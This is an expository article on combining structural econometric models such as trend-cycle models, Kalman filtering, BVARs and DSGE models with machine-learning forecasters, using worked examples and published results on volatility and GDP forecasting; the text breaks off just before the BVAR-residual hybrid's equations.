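# Combining machine-learning forecasts with structural econometric models in macroeconomic prediction

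## How a structural model and a machine-learning forecaster can be joined

Macroeconomic forecasting predicts economy-wide quantities such as output growth, inflation and unemployment, usually from one month to a few years ahead. Central banks set interest rates partly based on these forecasts. Forecasters can use structural econometric models or machine-learning models. A structural econometric model describes the economy through parts that an economist can name, such as a long-run trend, a business cycle or a shock to monetary policy. A machine-learning model is a flexible function fitted to past data. Its internal parts have no economic names, and forecasters choose among such models mainly by how well they predict.

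A structural model can trace a forecast of higher inflation to a named cause, but it usually has linear equations and few variables. A machine-learning model can take in a hundred series and fit curved or conditional relationships among them, but it doesn't provide an economic explanation for its forecast. Several researchers have therefore trained one kind of model on the output of the other, hoping to forecast more accurately than the structural model while still being able to explain the result. How well this works depends on what information the first model passes to the second, and on whether the second passes any back.

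### Structural time-series models

The plainest structural models treat a series as a sum of hidden parts. Jahan-Parvar, Knipp and Szerszeń (2024), in *Trend-Cycle Decomposition and Forecasting Using Bayesian Multivariate Unobserved Components*, trace the approach to the econometrician Andrew Harvey, who used it in 1985 to separate trends from cycles. With its four main parts the model reads

yₜ = μₜ + γₜ + cₜ + εₜ

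where yₜ is the observation in period t, often in logarithms. The trend μₜ is the slowly changing level. The seasonal part γₜ repeats within the year, though its pattern can change over time, and the cycle cₜ has a longer period than the seasonal. The irregular part εₜ is noise. Harvey, Koopman and Shephard, in *State Space and Unobserved Component Models*, add terms for outside influences and one-off interventions.

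The trend and the cycle each follow their own equation. In the lecture slides *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Stochastic Volatility Modelling*, Koopman (2020) lets the trend of a macroeconomic series rise each quarter by a growth rate that itself drifts. One of his versions of the cycle is a damped wave. Its frequency determines how long each cycle lasts, and its damping factor, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the wave dies out without new shocks. At a damping factor of 0.9, the wave loses more than half its height in two years. For quarterly data, Koopman restricts the cycle's period to between 6 and 48 quarters because business cycles typically last one and a half to twelve years.

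The data contain only the sum of these parts. Separating them requires assumptions, chiefly that shocks to the trend are permanent while shocks to the cycle fade. Still, each part has an interpretation, and Harvey, in *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter*, contrasts this with the older ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors without naming any component.

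Several series can share a component. Jahan-Parvar, Knipp and Szerszeń model US output, unemployment and consumer-price inflation with a separate trend for each and one common cycle, which every series follows with its own scale and delay. They pool the series partly because the samples are short. Their output data run from 1960 to early 2023, about 250 quarters. Even with three series, they fix the probability of a jump in volatility at 3%, because so few quarters contain little information about it. A far more flexible model will run into the limits of the data sooner than this small one does.

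All these models fit one template, the state-space form. A state equation describes how the hidden parts evolve, and an observation equation describes how the data depend on them. The smallest useful example is the local-level model, a drifting trend plus noise:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, with noise variance H (observation equation)

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ, with trend-shock variance Q (state equation)

Scott, in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, describes the local level model as a compromise between two extremes. If Q, the variance of changes in the trend, is zero, the trend never moves and the best forecast is the average of all past observations. If H, the variance of the observation noise, is zero, the best forecast is the latest observation. When both variances are above zero, the best forecast lies between the two and gives older observations less and less weight.

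### One step of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter finds this compromise. It keeps a running estimate of the hidden state and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty, and updates both whenever an observation arrives.

In this example, the predicted trend in quarterly inflation is 2.0 percent, with variance P = 1, before the new figure comes out. The noise variance is H = 1 and the trend-shock variance is Q = 0.5. The statistical office then publishes a figure of 4.0 percent. The step in Koopman's notation is as follows.

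1. The prediction error is v = 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. Its variance is F = P + H = 2, because an uncertain trend and the noise could both have produced the miss.
2. The gain, the share of the error that goes into the trend estimate, is K = P / F = 0.5.
3. The filtered trend is 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0. Its variance falls to (1 − K) × P = 0.5, since the observation carried information.
4. The model predicts no change in the trend, so the forecast for next quarter is 3.0. The variance of the predicted trend goes back up to 0.5 + Q = 1, because a new shock may hit in the meantime.

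So half of the surprise counts as news about the trend and half as noise. This split depends only on the assumed variances. With a noise variance of 3, the same data would have given a gain of 0.25 and a filtered trend of only 2.5. In this example, the predicted variance for next quarter is again 1, so the gain stays at 0.5 in every later quarter. The forecast is then half the latest observation, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on.

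In practice the variances H and Q are unknown, and the filter helps to estimate them. Each step yields an error v and a variance F, which are used to compute how probable the observation was under the model. A computer then searches for the values of H and Q that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the sample.

When an observation is missing, the gain is zero and the filter carries the state forward. Koopman points out that forecasting needs no further theory, because a future value can be treated as a missing observation. In the example, the forecast stays at 3.0 for every later quarter, while its variance (trend and noise together) grows from 2 at one quarter ahead to 3.5 at four.

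The estimate of 3.0 is filtered, meaning that it uses only data up to the current quarter. A smoother works backwards from the end of the sample and revises every past state using later data. Smoothed estimates describe the past more accurately, but training a forecasting model on them gives it information from the future, so Jahan-Parvar and colleagues use filtered estimates.

### Vector autoregressions and DSGE models

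A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts several series at once, each from the recent past of all of them. With N series and p lags, every equation has N × p + 1 coefficients. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) uses 120 monthly US series and six lags. A VAR containing all of them would need 721 coefficients per equation, but the first estimation window holds only 300 months, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. A Bayesian VAR, or BVAR, solves this problem by combining the data with prior values for the coefficients. Its estimates are an average of the prior and the data, weighted by how informative each is. Forecasters call the resulting pull towards the prior shrinkage.

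An ordinary VAR is not structural, because its residuals, the parts of the observations it did not predict, are correlated across equations and have no single economic meaning. An unexpectedly high interest rate may come from a central bank that has become stricter, or from one that reacted to bad inflation news in its usual way, and the residual mixes the two. A structural VAR adds assumptions that separate the residuals into named shocks, for instance that monetary policy cannot affect output within the same quarter. Carriero and colleagues use an ordinary Bayesian VAR as the econometric benchmark for machine learning, and it explains less than a structural model would.

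A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model starts from assumptions about how households, firms and a central bank behave, and economists derive the equations for the whole economy from them. The usual reference is the model that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib, Tan and Zhang, 2025) summarises it as having 46 equations and 29 structural parameters. Prices and wages adjust slowly, consumption depends on habit, and changing the pace of investment is costly. Seven shocks drive the model: technology, investment-specific technology, the risk premium, government spending, monetary policy, price markups and wage markups. The model is fitted to seven observed series, including output growth, inflation and the nominal interest rate.

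Once economists have solved it, a linearised DSGE model is again a state-space model. Drautzburg (2023), in *A Structural Approach to Combining External and DSGE Model Forecasts*, writes it as

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B εₜ and yₜ = C xₜ₋₁ + D εₜ

where x holds the states of the economy, y the data and ε the named shocks. The matrices A, B, C and D follow from the behavioural parameters. The Kalman filter therefore works here just as it does for the local-level model, and it yields estimates of the shocks along with the forecast. An economist can then present a shock decomposition, which says how much of the predicted path comes from monetary policy, how much from technology, and so forth.

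The two kinds of structural model are structural to different degrees. The parts of a trend-cycle model have an economic interpretation but are not derived from a theory of behaviour. A DSGE model is built on such a theory, but the names given to its shocks are accurate only if the theory is roughly right. Jahan-Parvar and colleagues note that DSGE estimates of the cycle tend to be sensitive to modelling assumptions and the choice of sample. Neither kind of model can easily capture a relationship that holds in a crisis but disappears in calm years, unless its builder anticipated it.

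### What machine learning adds

Tree ensembles and neural networks can find such relationships without the forecaster specifying them. A regression tree divides the data by thresholds. *Factor-augmented tree ensembles* (Pellegrino, 2021) uses the standard algorithm, which tries cuts on each predictor in turn and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared error when each side of the cut receives one constant prediction. It then repeats the search within each side. This produces rules such as "if credit is shrinking and unemployment is rising, predict a fall in output". A single tree tends to fit noise in the sample, so forecasters grow many trees on random resamples of the data and average their predictions. Pellegrino does this by bagging, the simplest version. Each layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and puts them through a simple nonlinear function.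 With enough layers or units, the network can approximate almost any smooth relationship.

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) divides forecast error into three parts: approximation error, which arises when the forecaster chooses a function of the wrong shape; estimation error, which arises when the sample is too small to estimate that function precisely; and error from the part of the future that is unpredictable. Flexible functions reduce approximation error but usually increase estimation error.

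Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared models on five US variables, at five horizons and over almost 40 years, varying one feature of the models at a time. Nonlinearity brought the largest improvement, particularly at long horizons, and helped most when uncertainty was high, when credit was tight and when housing bubbles burst. Using a wide set of predictors also helped. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, used deep neural networks to predict the range of possible US unemployment rates one month ahead, and found that shrinkage was essential but nonlinearity added little. The short horizon partly explains the difference, since unemployment seldom turns sharply within a month. The results show that a more flexible model is not always better.

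The shortage of data explains much of this. The quarterly US dataset that Chib and colleagues use covers 1947 to 2025 and has 312 observations of each variable, while a small network with 130 inputs and a single hidden layer of ten units has 1,321 weights to estimate. The sample also contains only about a dozen recessions from which to learn what happens in recessions. Adding more series does not increase that number, and neither does using monthly data, although it triples the number of observations.

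Machine learning can work on such samples, as the trees and kernel methods did in the comparison by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. They advise practitioners to compress the many predictors into a few common factors first and then apply the nonlinear function to those factors. The flexible model did best when a simpler statistical model had already organised its inputs in this way.

### Two stages and a way back

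A structural model can do that organising with more economics in it. Forecasters usually estimate the structural model on historical data first, then train a machine-learning model on its output. They may then feed the machine-learning output back into the structural model or its forecast. The local-level example shows what output the structural model can provide for the machine-learning model.

The structural model can pass estimated states, such as the filtered trend of 3.0 in this example, to the machine-learning forecaster. Pellegrino extracts a business cycle from a set of US indicators and feeds it to an ensemble of trees, which predicts the volatility of share prices. The trees then use one clean signal instead of many noisy series with trends and gaps.

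The structural model can also supply the machine-learning model with its residuals, here the surprise of 2.0. If the structural model were complete, its residuals would be unpredictable, so any pattern that the machine-learning model finds in them is something the structural model missed. Carriero and colleagues pass the residuals of a BVAR to a time-series foundation model, a network already trained on large collections of series from fields such as energy, transport and sales.

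The first stage can instead supply simulated data. With H = 1 and Q = 0.5, a computer can draw trend shocks and noise at random to produce any number of artificial quarters. Chib and colleagues do this with a DSGE model and use the output, mixed with real data, to train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Simulation addresses the shortage of observations but adds no new facts about the economy. The artificial quarters put what was already in the theory and the estimation sample into a form that a network can learn from, so the network also learns any errors in the theory.

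A machine-learning forecast can also be used with a structural model in three ways. The easiest is addition. If the structural forecast is 3.0 and the machine-learning model predicts a residual of 0.4, the combined forecast is 3.4. Carriero and colleagues use this method. It does not update the structural model, so the estimated trend is still 3.0 and none of the model's components explains the extra 0.4.

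A forecaster can instead add the outside forecast to the model's data as a noisy early reading of next quarter's figure. The Kalman filter then uses it to revise its estimates of the model's states. Drautzburg does this with a survey of professional forecasters.

The last way to join the two is to replace an equation in the structural model with a machine-learning model. In the local-level model, the trend moves because of a random shock ηₜ, which the model does not explain. *Deep-π\** (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, replaces that shock with neural networks, so that trend inflation moves with 122 observed indicators. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, are then used to attribute each movement in the trend to particular indicators.

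Most published work covers only part of the loop from structural model to machine learning and back:

| Work | Structural or econometric model | What it passes on | Second forecaster | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellegrino | Trend-cycle model | Estimated business cycle | Tree ensemble | None |
| Carriero and colleagues | BVAR | Residuals | Pretrained time-series model | Addition to the forecast |
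| Chib and colleagues | DSGE model | Simulated data | Transformer | None |
| Drautzburg | DSGE model | Nothing | Survey of human forecasters | Extra observation |
| Montes-Galdón | Trend-inflation model | Nothing; the networks sit inside the model | Neural networks | Replaced equation |

The gaps have practical reasons. Pellegrino wants to predict share-price volatility, which is outside the structural model, so there is no obvious way to feed the forecast back into that model. Chib and colleagues want a better forecaster and use the DSGE model to help build one. None of the five includes the most complete version, in which a machine-learning model trains on structural output and its forecast then revises the structural model's own states. One can build this version from parts that have been tested separately, but those tests don't show that the parts work together.

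### Judging a forecast

A flexible model can fit the past almost perfectly and still predict badly, so forecasters have to test it on periods they did not use to estimate it. They commonly do this by moving through the data in time order. Carriero and colleagues, for example, first estimate their econometric models on data up to December 1984 and forecast each month of 1985. They then add January 1985 to the sample, re-estimate the models, forecast the next twelve months, and continue this way to the end of 2022.

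The usual score for such a run is the RMSFE ratio. One squares the model's forecast errors, adds them up, divides by the same sum for a simple benchmark, and takes the square root:

RMSFE ratio = √(Σ e²(model) / Σ e²(benchmark))

If the benchmark misses by 1, −2 and 2 and the model by 1, −1 and 2, their squared errors sum to 9 and 6, and the ratio of the model's root mean squared error to the benchmark's is 0.82. A ratio below 1 means that the model beat the benchmark. Real margins are much smaller. In the tests by Carriero and colleagues, which cover 1985 to 2019 and use a one-lag autoregression as the benchmark, the BVAR's median ratio at one month ahead was 0.983, an improvement of less than 2%. Its ratio ranged from 0.827 to 1.158 across the 120 series. An ensemble of Bayesian regression trees had a median of 1.017, slightly worse than the benchmark. A hybrid that lowers the ratio by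 0.02 or 0.03 has done about as well as most advances in this field, and a good result on one series can easily be luck.

The errors are squared, so a few extreme months can also decide the outcome. Carriero and colleagues therefore end their main evaluation before the pandemic.

The RMSFE ratio measures only the accuracy of the central forecast, whereas predictive log likelihood scores the whole probability distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster assigned to the value that occurred, and higher is better. In the Kalman example, the forecast was 2.0 with variance 2 and the outcome was 4.0, which gives a score of about −2.27. A second forecaster who also predicted 2.0, but with a variance of 0.5, would have scored −4.57. Both have the same squared error, but the second scores lower because it was far too confident. For a central bank that worries about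 unlikely but damaging outcomes, this difference can matter more than a small gain in the accuracy of the central forecast. Chib and colleagues report predictive log likelihood, while Carriero and colleagues consider only point forecasts.

Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so a model trained on today's figures for 2007 uses information that was not available in 2007. Drautzburg's comparison of old and new releases shows visible gaps around that year for US output growth, and in the early 2000s for inflation. A strict test therefore uses data vintages, the figures as they stood at each forecast date. Drautzburg uses the vintages from 1997 to 2018, and Pellegrino takes macroeconomic series from ALFRED, a Federal Reserve archive of past releases. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for revisions, but their recursive design removes most of the problem by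 keeping later periods out of the training sample.

Pretrained models are harder to test strictly because their developers chose the training data and seldom dated it. For three of the models that Carriero and colleagues examined, the listed training data include many of the series the models were supposed to predict, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. *MACROCAST* (2026) offers one solution, which is to fine-tune the model anew at each forecast date on synthetic series from econometric models estimated only on the data vintage available on that date. This keeps later information out of the fine-tuning, but a complete guarantee would require the original pretraining data to exclude it too.

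## Training tree ensembles on an estimated business cycle

Economists have to estimate the business cycle from series such as employment and industrial production before they can forecast with it. Pellegrino estimates it with a structural time-series model, uses the estimate as an input to an ensemble of regression trees, and describes the combination as a hybrid of structural time series and machine learning. The trees predict the volatility of share prices, and they have to learn from the data how the cycle affects it, because economic theory offers much less guidance on this than on how output, jobs and prices move together over the cycle.

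### Estimating the cycle

The structural model covers nine monthly US series that begin in January 1984: capacity utilisation, industrial production, real consumption, total employment, the employment-population ratio, the unemployment rate, the oil price, and consumer-price inflation with and without food and energy. For each series the model reads

zₜ = τₜ + λ₀ψₜ + λ₁ψₜ₋₁ + … + λ₁₁ψₜ₋₁₁ + κₜ

where zₜ is the observation in month t and τₜ is a smooth trend. The business cycle ψₜ is common to all nine series, and κₜ is a smaller cycle that belongs to one series alone. The coefficients λ differ from series to series, so unemployment can respond to the cycle months after production does. Capacity utilisation is the exception. It moves one for one with the current cycle and ignores the lags, which fixes the scale on which the model measures ψ.

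A few restrictions give the common cycle its economic meaning. The two inflation series share one trend, which Pellegrino interprets as trend inflation. Because unemployment, consumption and inflation all depend on the same ψ, the model can capture Okun's law (unemployment falls when output rises above its trend) and the Phillips curve (inflation rises when output is above its trend). The estimated cycle turns at roughly the dates that the National Bureau of Economic Research gives for the start and end of US recessions.

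Even this small model has 96 λ coefficients, twelve for each of eight series, so Pellegrino shrinks them towards zero with a penalty that can grow with the lag. The penalty's strength is chosen to give the best expected forecast of headline inflation. The first-stage estimates therefore do not depend on how well the cycle predicts share prices in the second stage.

The trees then receive the last twelve values of the volatility series and 65 predictors built from ψ. These include the estimated cycle for the current month and the eleven before it, the structural model's forecasts for the next eleven months, the change from each month to the next, and the difference between the current month's value and each of the others. The extra columns put the cycle's path in a form that suits trees, without adding information to it. Because a tree splits on one column at a time, it needs several splits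 on the level of the cycle to express "the economy has weakened since spring", but only one if a column already holds the difference.

### How a tree splits and why bagging helps

Suppose the sample consists of six months, sorted here by the state of the cycle one month earlier:

| Cycle, previous month | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared return | 40 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

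Without a split, the best constant prediction is the mean of 18, and the squared errors add up to 1,024. A cut at −0.75, midway between −1 and −0.5, gives a prediction of 36 if the cycle was below that value and 9 otherwise, which reduces the total to 52. The cuts on either side leave 443 and 424, so the algorithm keeps this one. It then searches for cuts within each side and stops when a further cut would leave too few months in a group. Pellegrino set that minimum by testing different values on data up to January 2005, before the evaluation begins.

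A single tree's prediction can change sharply when one observation changes. If the third squared return had been 30 instead of 12, the best cut would have moved to the right of it, and the prediction for a cycle of −0.5 would have jumped from 9 to 34. Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) reduces this sensitivity by averaging trees grown on random resamples. An unusual month appears in some resamples and not in others, so it can no longer determine the forecast alone. Drawing months at random scrambles their order, but each month keeps its own lagged predictors, which preserves the relationship the tree has to fit.

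If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 500 trees, the variance falls from 1 to 0.501, and more trees would barely lower it further. The trees share the remaining error because they all come from one short sample. A random forest lowers ρ by allowing only a random subset of the predictors at each cut, which makes the trees less alike.

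Pellegrino used simulated data to find out when bagging predicts better than a linear regression. The target was a weighted average of two responses to the previous period's simulated cycle, one proportional to the cycle and one that jumps when the cycle crosses zero. The weight w on the jump ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each weight and for samples of 100 and 200 periods, Pellegrino generated 1,000 datasets, fitted both methods on the first half of each and predicted the second half. The linear regression did better only when the relationship was close to linear, and even a minor jump was enough for bagging to predict better. The result held when Pellegrino added random noise to the cycle with the same variance as the cycle's own shocks.

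The simulation's design favours the trees. The simulated target contains no noise of its own, so only error in measuring the cycle can mislead a flexible model. In real macroeconomic samples, noise in the target is the main reason flexible models forecast worse than simpler ones. The target also jumps at a threshold, which a tree can reproduce with one split. The simulation shows that bagging can exploit a nonlinear link to an imperfectly measured cycle, but gives little idea of how often it will do so in practice.

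### The test on share-price volatility

For the real data, Pellegrino measured the volatility of ten Wilshire share indices by their squared monthly returns. The indices cover the whole US market and its large, mid-sized and small companies, with separate indices for value shares (those that look cheap relative to the company's accounts) and growth shares (those of companies that investors expect to expand). The test runs from February 2005 to January 2021. Pellegrino re-estimated the models and forecast one month ahead each time the archive recorded a new data vintage, 861 times in all. Because these vintages fall within only 192 months, they amount to far fewer than 861 independent tests.

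The numbers below are mean squared errors divided by those of a benchmark that always predicts zero. This benchmark is easy to beat because a squared return is never negative. The more useful comparison is between trees that use past volatility alone and trees that also use the cycle.

| Index | Before Covid, volatility only | Before Covid, with cycle | After Covid, volatility only | After Covid, with cycle |
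|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 0.760 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.739 |
| Large | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Large value | 0.770 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.773 |
| Large growth | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.729 | 0.689 |
| Mid-sized | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Mid-sized value | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.863 | 0.859 |
| Mid-sized growth | 0.835 | 0.720 | 0.799 | 0.732 |
| Small | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.788 | 0.767 |
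| Small value | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| Small growth | 1.132 | 0.683 | 1.007 | 0.713 |

Using the estimated cycle lowers the error in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is small value shares after Covid, where the ratio rises from 0.816 to 0.823, although Pellegrino writes that the cycle improves the forecasts for every target. Most of the gains are small. Before Covid, the median reduction is about 3% in mean squared error, or 1.6% in RMSFE.

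Small growth shares are the outlier. In the pre-Covid data, adding the cycle lowered their error ratio from 1.132 to 0.683, which is about the level of the other indices. Much of this gain comes from a poor baseline, since the trees that used only past volatility did worse than a constant prediction of zero.

Pellegrino finds the cycle most useful for small and mid-sized companies, and attributes this to their dependence on bank credit, which becomes scarce in recessions. The table only partly supports this explanation. Before Covid, the cycle reduced the error by 8% for large growth shares, 14% for mid-sized ones and 40% for small ones, but by less than 3% for each of the value indices. Small value companies presumably need banks as much as small growth companies do, yet their forecasts hardly improved.

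Pellegrino also repeated the test with ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, in place of the trees. Before Covid, adding the cycle made the forecasts worse for seven of the ten indices. After Covid it made them worse for all ten, with errors between 1.77 and 3.62 times those of the zero benchmark. This is probably because the collapse of activity in 2020 produced values of the cycle far outside their earlier range, and a linear model multiplies such values by its coefficients however extreme they are. A tree can only predict an average of past outcomes, which protected the ensembles in 2020 but also prevents them from predicting a new high or low.

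### Forecasting GDP growth from estimated factors

Pellegrino forecasts volatility, which is a financial target, and does not feed the forecasts back into the trend-cycle model. Studies that forecast GDP growth are closer to ordinary macroeconomic forecasting, but most start from a dynamic factor model, which explains a large panel of series with a few hidden factors that evolve over time. Like a trend-cycle model, it has a state-space form, and the Kalman filter estimates its factors. But these factors summarise how the series move together and have no economic labels, so they provide less structural explanation to pass on to the machine-learning model.

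*Dynamic Factor Trees and Forests* (Wochner, 2020) joins the two stages more tightly. An ordinary tree predicts a constant for each group of observations, but Wochner's trees use model-based recursive partitioning to fit a separate factor-based forecasting model in each group. The state of the business cycle determines the groups, so the factors can affect growth differently in recessions and expansions. If the data don't support a split, the tree has a single group and reduces to the standard dynamic factor model.

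Wochner tested the trees and forests on short-term US GDP growth, using more than 375 indicators from 1967 to 2018. Their mean squared forecast error was almost 20% lower than the dynamic factor model's, which corresponds to an RMSFE ratio of about 0.89, a large margin in this field. Forecasts improved in both recessions and expansions. *Dynamic Factor Trees and Forests* (Ehmann, 2022), an updated version of the same working paper, reports the same gain.

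An improvement like this can come partly from the factors and partly from the trees. The results in *Nowcasting US GDP Using Tree-Based Ensemble Models and Dynamic Factors* (Soybilgen and Yazgan, 2021) make it possible to separate the two. Soybilgen and Yazgan sorted more than 100 monthly series into ten groups, such as the labour market, housing and prices, and extracted two factors from each group. They then used 228 monthly data vintages to predict GDP growth for every quarter from the second quarter of 2000 to the fourth quarter of 2018. They made six predictions for each quarter, starting two months before it began and ending on its final day. The average root mean squared errors, in percentage points of quarterly growth, were as follows.

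| Model | Inputs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2 factors from the whole panel | 0.597 |
| Linear regression | 20 factors from ten groups | 0.455 |
| Bagged trees | 20 factors from ten groups | 0.442 |
| Random forest | 20 factors from ten groups | 0.429 |

Better factors cut the error by 24% without any machine learning. Replacing the linear regression with a random forest cut it by another 6%, while replacing it with plain bagging, Pellegrino's method, cut it by 3%. When Soybilgen and Yazgan estimated the models on a moving window of recent data instead of the full history, the forest's advantage over the same linear regression rose to 9%.

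However, the linear regression had the lowest root mean squared error for the earliest prediction of each quarter, when almost no data on that quarter existed. Its early predictions were also better during the 2008–9 financial crisis, when one would expect a nonlinear model to be most useful. A tree that predicts constants cannot forecast growth below its averages of past outcomes, which may have made it less accurate when growth fell so sharply. Wochner's trees avoid this limit because they have a forecasting model in each group, which could be why they kept their advantage in recessions.

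Soybilgen and Yazgan also compared their trees with GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's public nowcast, which predicts the components of GDP with linear models and adds them up. Between 2011 and 2018, the random forest had a lower mean absolute error than GDPNow at the end of the quarter's first month (0.223 against 0.259). By the end of the quarter, GDPNow had the lower error (0.154 against 0.198). Many of the components are nearly known by then, and a model that follows the accounting rules of GDP can use them directly.

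Neural networks can replace the trees. *Bridging Dynamic Factor Models and Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Nowcasting GDP* (2024) does this for South Korea, and its nowcasts follow the sudden drop during Covid more closely than those of a dynamic factor model. The more recent *MACROCAST* uses estimated states only indirectly. One source of its synthetic training series is a dynamic factor model with at most three factors, and the network trains on the series, not on the estimated factors.

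### How smoothed states leak the future

All these designs depend on whether the training data contain filtered or smoothed states. In the local-level example, the filtered estimate of today's trend was 3.0. If the next observation is 5.0, the surprise is 2.0, and the smoother raises the estimate by a quarter of that, to 3.5.

Suppose a forecaster trains a machine-learning model to predict the next observation from today's trend and past data. With smoothed states, the training sample pairs an input of 3.5 with an outcome of 5.0. The model can reconstruct the filtered value of 3.0 from the past data, multiply the 0.5 difference between the smoothed and filtered values by four, and add the result to 3.0 to get exactly 5.0. The same rule works for every other period smoothed in this way, so the model fits the training sample perfectly. In live use, however, the rule adds nothing to the Kalman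 filter's forecast. No later observation exists at the end of the sample, so the smoothed and filtered values are identical and the rule returns 3.0, which the filter had already predicted. When the smoother uses many later observations, the smoothed value still leaks information about the next one, but less exactly, because it mixes the surprises from all of them.

This can happen even when the target is not part of the structural model. For example, a smoothed estimate of the cycle for August 2008 uses data on job losses from that autumn, so it helps to "predict" the turmoil in share prices during the same months.

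Orphanides and van Norden (2004), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, predicted US consumer-price inflation over the coming year with twelve measures of the output gap. The output gap is the difference between output and its trend, so it is another name for the cycle in output. Many of the measures appeared to improve the forecasts when they were calculated with hindsight, from 2003 data. When the gaps were calculated only from data available to forecasters at the time, the forecasts were much less accurate, and often worse than forecasts that left the gap out. The real-time gaps looked even less useful when compared with a simple regression on past inflation and output growth. The regressions were linear and had few coefficients, so overfitting by a flexible model did not cause the loss of accuracy.

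The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure for each vintage. Pellegrino cites the warnings of Orphanides and van Norden as the reason for the real-time test, and defines every predictor as an estimate based on information available at the forecast date. Soybilgen and Yazgan run a smoother, as does *MACROCAST*, but only within each vintage. No information from after the forecast date enters the calculation, so the published forecast errors are valid measures of real-time performance. However, the smoother uses later data within the vintage to estimate past states in the training sample, and no such data exist for the state that produces the forecast. The model therefore trains on more precise estimates than it receives when it forecasts.

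### Errors in the estimated cycle

Using data vintages excludes later data, but it does not make the latest estimate of the cycle accurate. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured the inaccuracy by applying eight methods to US output, using the vintages from 1965 to 1997. They compared each real-time gap with the same method's estimate from the 2000 vintage. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. The correlation between real-time and final gaps ranged from 0.49 to 0.89, depending on the method.

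To find the source of the revisions, they first replaced the original data with the revised data, then the original parameter estimates with those from the full sample, and finally the filtered states with smoothed ones. Revisions to the published data mattered, but the main problem was the inability to locate the trend at the end of a sample. A fall in output may be the start of a recession or of a lower trend, and only later quarters show which. Two of the eight methods also used inflation to estimate the gap, but they were no more reliable. That is a reason for caution about Pellegrino's larger model, which relies on several related series to identify the cycle.

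The errors also persist. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, so if the estimated gap is too high now, it will probably stay too high for a year or more. The noise in Pellegrino's simulation was a new random draw each period, which is much easier to average out.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates no longer have the downward bias they had in the 1980s, but that the revisions are still as large as the gap itself. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) is more favourable. From 2017 onwards, the estimates its model produces using only data up to each date stay close to the final ones. However, these estimates use revised data, and the newest have had the least time to change.

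Econometricians use the term "generated regressor" for a predictor that is itself an estimate. Its errors carry over into any model that uses it, and how much harm they do depends on that model. If the structural model is right, the filtered state is the expected value of the true state given the data so far. A linear forecast depends only on that expected value, so uncertainty about the state makes the forecast less precise without biasing it. This may be why Orphanides and van Norden, in limited experiments with their inflation regressions, found that it made little difference whether they used smoothed or filtered gaps from the same vintage.

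Trees are more exposed because they work with thresholds. The rule from the six-month example predicts 36 when the cycle is below −0.75 and 9 otherwise. If that rule is correct for the true cycle, and the latest filtered estimate is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, the tree predicts 9. But there is a 31% chance that the true cycle is already below −0.75, so the correct expectation is 0.31 × 36 + 0.69 × 9, or about 17. A tree trained on smoothed states would make this mistake repeatedly in the early months of a recession, when the filtered estimate reflects only part of the fall.

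Training on filtered states largely avoids the problem. The sample then includes earlier months in which the estimate was −0.5 but the economy was in worse shape, and the tree averages over those outcomes. It fits the relationship between the estimate and the target, which the forecaster will use. The match is still imperfect if the filter runs on a single recent vintage, because the old states then reflect revised data and parameters estimated on the full sample. The strictest solution is to store the estimates made at each past date. Orphanides and van Norden had to re-estimate each of their state-space models 139 times to build such a record for 1969 to 2003.

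None of this helps if the structural model is wrong. *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) gives an example using US GDP from 1947 to 2023 and a standard model in which the trend grows at a constant average rate and the cycle depends on its last two values. The Kalman filter places the trend below actual GDP from 1965 to 2008, so the estimated cycle stays positive through several recessions. A tree that splits the data at a cycle value of zero would separate one era of growth from another and leave booms and recessions mixed together. Columns of monthly changes in the cycle, like Pellegrino's, would be less affected, because taking differences removes most of a slow-moving error.

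Pellegrino's test used only real-time estimates of the cycle, so its forecast errors already include the effect of all these problems, but the size of that effect can't be determined from the errors alone. Running the same trees on hindsight estimates, as Orphanides and van Norden did with their inflation regressions, would give an upper limit on how much a better first stage could improve the forecasts.

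## Predicting a vector autoregression's residuals with a pretrained model

Carriero and colleagues build their hybrid on the residuals of a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) of 120 monthly US series, which they forecast with a pretrained time-series model. Residuals are easier to work with than Pellegrino's estimate of the business cycle, because both the published figure and the model's fitted value are known. Nobody observes the true business cycle, so a forecaster can't tell how wrong Pellegrino's estimate is in any given month. Since a BVAR is econometric but not strictly structural, a forecast of its residuals can improve the prediction without explaining it.

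### How the hybrid makes a forecast

At each forecast date t, Carriero and colleagues estimate the BVAR on the data up to t and use it to predict every series up to twelve months ahead. Three equations then give the hybrid forecast of each series:

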